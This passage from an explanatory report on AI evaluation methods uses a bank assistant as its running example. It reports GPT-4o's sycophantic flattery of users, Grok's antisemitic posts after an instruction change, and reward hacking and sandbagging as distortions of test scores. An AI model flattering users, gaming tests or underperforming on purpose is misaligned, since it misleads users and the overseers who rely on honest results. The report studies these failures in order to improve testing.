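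Faulty test environments had the opposite effect, making agents look less capable. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. If an agent failed 40 of 100 tasks and 40% of those failures involved such faults, it might have completed anywhere from 60 to 76 tasks in a working environment.

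The joint exercises did not always repeat the same test independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and annotated the results in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran those tests on its own platform. Unlike the arithmetic test, the main fraud results therefore can't show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

### The July 2026 guide and its open questions

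The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), turned some of these lessons into advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends scoring every system in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It advises evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of test cases and report results on another, because they could otherwise keep rewording a prompt until it happened to suit the scored questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the cases for refinement and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score.

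The guide covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, most problems specific to agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results. A bank would need help with all of these to evaluate an assistant that issues refunds.

NAAIMES acknowledges several open questions, including whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice and how to detect evaluation awareness that a model does not express. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in February 2026 that the network's members agreed that whole systems need to be tested but had not settled on a method. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first which results would change their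 next step, then begin with light tests. A small credit union could follow that advice by dropping any test whose result would not affect its decision.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

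OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None |

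OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company gave more weight to the user trial than to the experts' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main training signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The trial's measures included the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

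A small trial can also miss rare but serious conversations. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 10,000 sought encouragement for a dangerous decision, that would be 50,000 people a week, but a trial of 10,000 users would include only about one.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI made these promises a week after the failure, so they do not show that the new process works. Its account of the missing test is credible, because it had little reason to invent one. OpenAI did not say how often the model had been sycophantic.

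### Altered instructions at Grok

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI publicly apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, restored old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist.

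If xAI's explanation is right, the underlying model would have scored the same on a safety benchmark before and after the update. To catch the problem, xAI would have had to test the complete chatbot, with its new instructions, on extremist posts. A bank faces a similar risk if an engineer tells its assistant to match each customer's tone, because an angry customer might then receive an abusive reply. The bank should rerun its safety tests after such an edit, even if the model has not changed.

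### Incident counts without failure rates

The GPT-4o and Grok cases each reveal a missing test, but neither shows how often chatbots fail. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations, and incident databases don't have one.

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. The total also depends on how a database finds its cases. An OECD monitor, which uses software to collect news reports in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which favours prominent cases and English-language media.

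News coverage also distorts the mix of reported failures. An antisemitic chatbot makes headlines, but a bank assistant that quotes an old fee to 1,000 customers may not. A bank that chose its tests by counting published incidents would probably neglect the mistakes its own customers are most likely to encounter.

### How companies check their agents

Companies that use AI agents rely heavily on people to check them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and analysed survey responses about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 31 respondents who answered the survey question about checking methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 57% to 86%.

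Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Some worked in regulated fields with little public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. Others customised their agents so much for each client that a shared test was impractical. One team's insurance agent received feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

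Some teams have an LLM judge estimate its confidence in each reply. Experts review the replies with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. This saves time, but the reviewed replies are not representative of the whole set. Suppose the bank's judge has low confidence in 100 of 1,000 replies, and experts find that 40 of them are bad. They also check a random 90 of the other 900 and find three bad ones, which suggests about 30 bad replies among the 900. The estimated failure rate is therefore (40 + 30)/1,000, or 7%. Dividing the 43 bad replies found by the 190 reviewed would give 23%.

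Human checks also protect users. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A bank whose employees correct an assistant's drafts may receive few complaints, but that record would be poor evidence for letting the assistant reply without review.

These percentages do not represent all companies. Pan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and events for agent developers, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They also chose systems that had reached deployment or a trial, which excluded projects that failed earlier. The study ended in November 2025, and practice may have changed since.

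In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, although 41% named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle. The businesses reported this themselves, and a company can have a policy without testing anything. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 38% of developers named technical performance as their top challenge, while only 3% named governance.

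### Drawing test cases from logged conversations

A company that doesn't know what to test can start with error analysis. A reviewer reads a sample of real conversations, notes what went wrong in each, groups similar problems and counts them. The team then decides which problems to test for and turns some of the conversations into test cases by recording the correct response to each.

Suppose a reviewer at the bank reads 200 randomly chosen conversations and finds these problems (the numbers are invented):

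| Problem | Conversations | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a request to speak to a person | 18 | LLM judge, compared with human labels |
| Quotes an old fee | 5 | Code that looks up the current fee |
| Issues a refund without an identity check | 1 | Code that searches the log |

The bank might write the refund test first, even though that problem was the rarest, because a single case could let a thief take a customer's money.

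*Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) shows what can happen when a team doesn't read its conversations before choosing what to test. Husain and a colleague tried the Anthropic tool introduced in Martin's article on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool recommended a test of call transfers before either of them had reviewed the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem. It then combined four possible mistakes into one pass-or-fail result, including failing to ask for confirmation exactly once and describing the software's workings aloud to the caller. A developer who saw only "fail" would not know which mistake to fix. Husain sells a course on evaluation and so has a stake in teaching people to do this work themselves, but also praised the tool for finding problems that other automated methods had missed.

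Random sampling lets the bank estimate how often each problem occurs, which it can't do from published incidents. For the refund problem, one case in 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.8%. If the reviewer had read only conversations that led to complaints, they might have found more problems, but the bank would have learned little about how common those problems were.

Even a random sample will usually miss very rare failures, and logs contain only what customers have already tried. The bank therefore still needs red teaming to find attacks no one has yet used against its assistant.

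## Ways of combining the dimensions into one decision

A bank with results on all four dimensions still has to make one decision, such as which assistant to launch. This is hard when no assistant is best on all four, which can happen because improving an assistant on one dimension can make it worse on another.

### Evidence of trade-offs

Stanford HAI summarises three studies of trade-offs, only one of which tested language models. In that study, Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 models on accuracy, robustness and avoidance of toxic text. GPT-4 led on accuracy (0.67) and robustness (0.91), but the much smaller Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B were robust but scored only 0.39 and 0.42 on avoiding toxicity.

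The remaining two studies concern other kinds of AI. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces. They tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify individual records. It improved privacy but reduced fairness and explainability, and it lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. Stronger privacy protection made the model 14.8 percentage points less accurate at identifying Alzheimer's disease. The effect was worst for hospitals with little data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

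These two studies give better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the training and measured what happened. Cecchini and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways, so their results don't show that making a model more accurate makes it more toxic. The size of a trade-off depends on the method. In the face experiments, training on more varied images was meant to improve robustness, but it also improved accuracy and explainability, with only minor losses of privacy and fairness.

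A bank choosing between finished products needs to know that the most accurate model may not be the safest, but it doesn't need to know why. Stanford HAI found no shared framework for measuring or comparing such trade-offs, so the bank has to choose a method itself.

### Weighted averages

Suppose the bank has tested three assistants on 200 cases per dimension. Each score is the share of cases passed (all the numbers are invented):

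| Assistant | Quality | Safety | Governance | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. Any of the three assistants can win:

| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.783 | B |
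| Quality 0.4, the others 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.782 | A |
| Ethics 0.4, the others 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.806 | C |

Small changes in the weights are enough to change the winner. If quality has weight *w* and the other dimensions share the rest equally, A's lead over B is

0.12*w* − 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.17*w* − 0.05.

A therefore scores higher than B when quality has a weight above about 29%. With equal weights, B leads A by less than one percentage point. That lead could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly four points if the two assistants' errors are independent.

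Weights also set the trade-off between dimensions. If quality counts 0.4 and safety 0.2, the bank is treating one point of quality as worth two points of safety. A manager who would reject that trade-off might still approve the weights, because 0.4 and 0.2 look harmless. Raza and colleagues require the bank to declare the weights before scoring, which stops a manager from picking them to suit a favourite supplier but doesn't ensure that they reflect trade-offs the bank would accept.

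The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Some analysts rescale each dimension so that the best system scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With equal weights, A would then average 0.56, B 0.54 and C 0.44, so A would win instead of B.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

An evaluator can avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the systems on each dimension. One method is majority voting, in which one system beats another if it is better on more dimensions. A beats B by two dimensions to one, with a tie on governance, and B beats C by three to one. A and C tie at two each, although a consistent ranking would put A above C.

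With real models the result can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on HELM's version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, three measures put three models in these orders:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
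| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and measures, so cycles are easy to find but not necessarily typical.

Averaging each system's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another system can then change the order of the existing ones. Suppose a supplier offers the bank assistant D, which scores 0.01 less than C on every dimension. Nobody would choose D over C, yet it affects the contest between A and B (a lower average rank is better, and tied systems share a rank):

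| Assistants compared | A's average rank | B's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| A, B and C | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| A, B, C and D | 2.38 | 2.13 |

C and D both come between B and A on safety, so each one moves A further down. Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, even though Llama 2 was the least accurate model on the list.

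The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. With at least three systems and at least two dimensions, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate dimensions.
- If one system beats another on every dimension, it also beats it overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
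- No single dimension always decides the result.

Majority voting violates the consistency condition, and averaging ranks violates the one about pairs. According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to multi-task benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. More varied tasks give a fuller picture of the systems but are more likely to produce conflicting rankings.

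The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may sound, because the rankings don't always conflict in the worst ways. Suppose the systems can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks systems lower the further they are from its best point on the line. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. It does not hold for the bank's three systems, because the one in the middle of the line could never come last, and A, B and C each come last on some dimension.

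Arrow's conditions also leave out the size of the differences. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that a lead of 0.0001 counts the same as a lead of 1,000 when only the order matters. A weighted average uses the size of each lead, so the theorem does not rule it out, but the bank then has to choose a scale and defend its weights.

### Gates and how to choose them

A gate is a minimum score on one dimension that high scores on other dimensions cannot offset. Suppose the bank requires at least 0.80 on safety and 0.75 on governance. A fails on safety, C fails on governance, and only B passes. Adding D does not change these results, because the bank compares each score with a fixed minimum rather than with other systems' scores.

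The exact score at which to set a gate is often somewhat arbitrary, since a system that scores 0.80 is hardly safer than one that scores 0.79. The bank can check how much the choice matters by trying different gates. In this example, B is the only assistant to pass with any safety gate above 0.70 and up to 0.90, combined with any governance gate above 0.60 and up to 0.80, so two managers who chose different gates within those ranges would still buy the same assistant.

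The bank can also derive a gate from the harm the gate is meant to prevent. If the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month and wrongly pays £50 on 1% of them, the bank loses £5,000 a month. If the bank will accept a loss of at most £500 a month, the gate should be 0.1%. Another reasonable gate is the rate at which the bank's own employees make the same mistake.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, discuss thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping an employee attack a power station's network. They want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and closely related to the threat, and they want experts to be able to agree on whether a result has crossed it. Above all, evaluators should set the threshold while designing the test, because arguing about it is much more damaging once the results are in. The researchers have not tested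 this advice experimentally, but it addresses the worst form of arbitrariness, in which someone changes the threshold so that a favoured product passes.

Gates discard information, because a system that barely passes looks the same as one that passes easily. A supplier therefore has little reason to improve beyond the minimum. If several assistants pass, the bank needs another method to choose between them, such as a weighted average. If none passes, the bank can give one of them a smaller job, for example by having staff approve every refund.

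### Profiles and structured arguments

A bank could also keep the four scores separate, to show where each assistant is weak and to expose gaps in the testing that an average would hide. Raza and colleagues mark a dimension "not applicable" when no suitable test exists, instead of giving it a zero. The bank should use a different label for a dimension it hasn't tested, or a reader might assume there is no risk when the risk is unknown.

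A profile alone doesn't give managers enough to act on, which is the usual complaint about profiles. The profile of the bank's four assistants rules out D, which is worse than C on everything, but doesn't show which of the other three to choose. Managers can use a profile more easily if the bank applies its gates first and then describes the remaining options in practical terms. For example, choosing B over A means 12 more poor answers in every 100 quality tests and 20 fewer failures in every 100 safety tests, which a manager can weigh without knowing any statistics.

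A structured assurance argument, often called a safety case, divides a main claim about a system into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The bank's main claim might be that the assistant can issue refunds without staff review. That depends on the assistant checking customers' identities, fraudsters being unable to talk their way past the check, and someone noticing if either of these stops being true. The bank can use a log, an attack test and a monitoring record to support the same argument, even though averaging them would make no sense.

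AI developers have begun to write documents of this kind. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers threats one at a time. For new chemical or biological weapons, it describes the threat, the models concerned, their capabilities and behaviour, and the company's precautions, then gives an overall assessment of the risk.

This structure lets a critic attack a particular step. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also cites its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic used. A single safety score would have given METR much less to examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around such claims, with evaluators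 trying to verify or refute each one.

The main danger of a structured argument is that it can persuade people despite a gap in its reasoning. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, developers usually don't explain why their results, which often show strong capabilities, indicate that a model is safe. Structured arguments also take time and skill to check, and two suppliers' arguments may be hard to compare. A small credit union might do better with a few gates and a short written reason for each.

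### A test plan for the bank's assistant

These methods work best together. The bank can write its argument as a list of claims, set gates for the most serious ones and report everything else as a profile. The gates should apply to individual claims, because a governance score of 0.80 could mean that the assistant skipped the identity check in every case it failed.

The bank should begin with the decision it has to make, as Gekker and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that the company's safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training and research should address. The bank's decision might be whether assistant B should issue refunds of up to £50 from 1 March without staff review. The alternatives are to launch with staff review or to launch without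 refunds. The bank can postpone any test that could not change its choice among these three options.

Next, the bank lists the harms and rules that bear on this decision. Anthropic distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from those who ask for something innocent that carries a risk, such as the right dose of a drug. The bank's list therefore needs to include both a fraudster who asks for another customer's card number and a customer in debt who asks for a larger overdraft. The team can find more problems by reading logged conversations, and it can turn each company rule into test cases, as it did with the refund rule. It can leave out harms that the assistant has no way to cause. For example, if the assistant can't transfer money between accounts, the team doesn't need to test for misdirected transfers yet.

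The bank then matches each claim to evidence and, where appropriate, a gate (the numbers are illustrations):

| Claim | Dimension | Evidence | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers questions about fees correctly | Quality | 400 questions sampled from logs | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 90% |
| Someone with only the chat window and 20 tries can't obtain another customer's data | Safety | 300 attack goals, including adaptive attacks | No goal reached |
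| The assistant never issues a refund without an identity check | Governance | 3,000 simulated refund requests, with code searching the log | No failures |
| Managers approve changes before they go live | Governance | Every change in the past three months | No late or missing approvals |
| Customers in debt find the assistant's wording acceptable | Ethics | Ratings from 200 customers who have missed payments and 200 who have not | None |

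Ratings can't settle the last claim, so it has no gate. Instead, the manager responsible for lending sees both groups' ratings, chooses the wording and records why. The ban on discrimination still needs a gate.

For each row, the bank can ask what the test actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions Batalis learned in a scientific journal club. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of four cities. Similarly, a multiple-choice test about fees wouldn't show that the assistant quotes the right fee when a customer asks.

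### Matching the test set-up to the claim

The right set-up depends on the kind of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. The last column applies them to the bank:

| Claim | Set-up | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do something | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Whether the assistant could handle card disputes |
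| One system is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both | Whether B gives better answers than A |
| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the assumed attacker | Whether a fraudster can obtain card numbers |

The budget can greatly affect test results. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The experiments with repeated attempts showed that the results of attack tests also depend on the budget.

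OpenAI's playbook does not settle how to test a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Yet Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Several of the bank's claims are also about propensities, including the one about identity checks. Tests of these claims should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, with the real instructions, tools and mix of customers. Testing with the strongest possible prompting would measure an assistant the bank doesn't intend to launch.

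Anthropic and OpenAI develop models that are evaluated with these tests, so a buyer should consider whose interests their advice serves. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own agent software. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but it also ensures that OpenAI's models are tested in software designed for them. The advice to match tests to claims is easier to trust because Batalis, who writes with a university research centre rather than for a developer, makes much the same point.

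### Sample sizes for rare failures

Two of the gates allow no failures in testing but, as with the auditor's sample of approvals, a clean result only limits how high the failure rate could be. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely. For 300 independent tests,

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05,

so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. With *n* clean tests, the answer is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small, which statisticians call the rule of three.

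| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This is why the refund claim needs 3,000 tests. After 300 tests without a failure, the bank could not rule out 100 unauthorised refunds in every 10,000 requests (1%), which is ten times its limit. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the upper bound to 1.6%, and the bank would need about 473 tests with only one failure to bring it back to 1%.

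The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an engineer writes 30 refund requests and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the 300 tests give only as much information as 30, and the upper bound is close to 9.5%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and a fraudster will look for whatever the testers missed.

For very rare failures, changing the system can be easier than testing it. The bank could program the refund tool to reject any request without a completed identity check. The assistant could still make the mistake, but no money would move. Engineers can check a few lines of ordinary code much more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

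### Checking and reporting the results

The bank should measure its LLM judge's mistakes separately for each claim, especially where the gate allows no failures. If a judge catches only 60% of violations and flags none in 300 tests, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1.7%, compared with 1% for a judge that catches every violation. If that is too high, the bank can use code to search the log, as in the refund test, or have staff read more of the conversations.

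Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts for problems that distort scores. OpenAI lists five:

- **Reward hacking:** the system gets credit through a shortcut.
- **Refusals:** the system declines the task, which hides what it can do.
- **Contamination:** the system has seen the answers or can look them up.
- **Broken problems:** the test is unfair or impossible to pass.
- **Sandbagging:** the system deliberately does badly because it recognises a test.

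Excluding successes that came from reward hacking can greatly lower a capability estimate. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about six after reviewers removed those successes.

The bank should report a confidence interval with every score and decide in advance whether the score itself or the lower end of the interval has to clear the gate. In the earlier comparison, B passed 80% of 200 governance cases, for a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. It cleared the 75% gate only because the bank applied the gate to the score itself. If the lower end had to clear the gate, B would fail with 200 cases but just pass with the same score on 300. For the fee questions, where the bank uses this stricter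 rule, the assistant needs at least 372 correct answers out of 400, or 93%.

Having many gates also makes a sound assistant more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent gates, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The bank could allow one retest with new cases, provided it agrees to this beforehand. Unlimited retests would be much worse, because a bad assistant with a 5% chance of passing each attempt would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

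Most of these results measure different things, so the final report should not average them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two separate factors even among safety benchmarks. One page could list each claim, the result with its interval, whether it passed its gate, and who accepted any remaining risk.

### Changes that trigger new tests

The results apply to one version of the assistant, under one set of rules, against the attacks that the testers tried. The bank should therefore decide before the launch which changes will require new tests:

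| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals share a new way to fool banks' assistants | Add the attack and rerun the safety tests |
| Policy | The refund limit rises to £100 | Relabel the affected cases and rerun them |
| Context | The assistant becomes available to customers aged 16 and 17 | Review the list of harms and gather new ratings |
| System | The supplier updates the model, or an engineer edits its instructions | Rerun all the automated tests |
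| Test | The bank replaces its LLM judge | Score the same responses with both judges |

The last row matters because a new judge can make an unchanged assistant look better or worse. METR faced a similar problem when it expanded its task set and switched testing software. It reported the change and retested models under the new set-up so that readers could still compare them.

Each claim should also specify the exact version it covers. According to METR's review, Anthropic's February risk report applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not to the later Claude Mythos Preview. If the bank's supplier replaces the model behind assistant B, the bank can use the old results to help choose what to test first, but the new model has to pass the gates itself before it issues any refunds.
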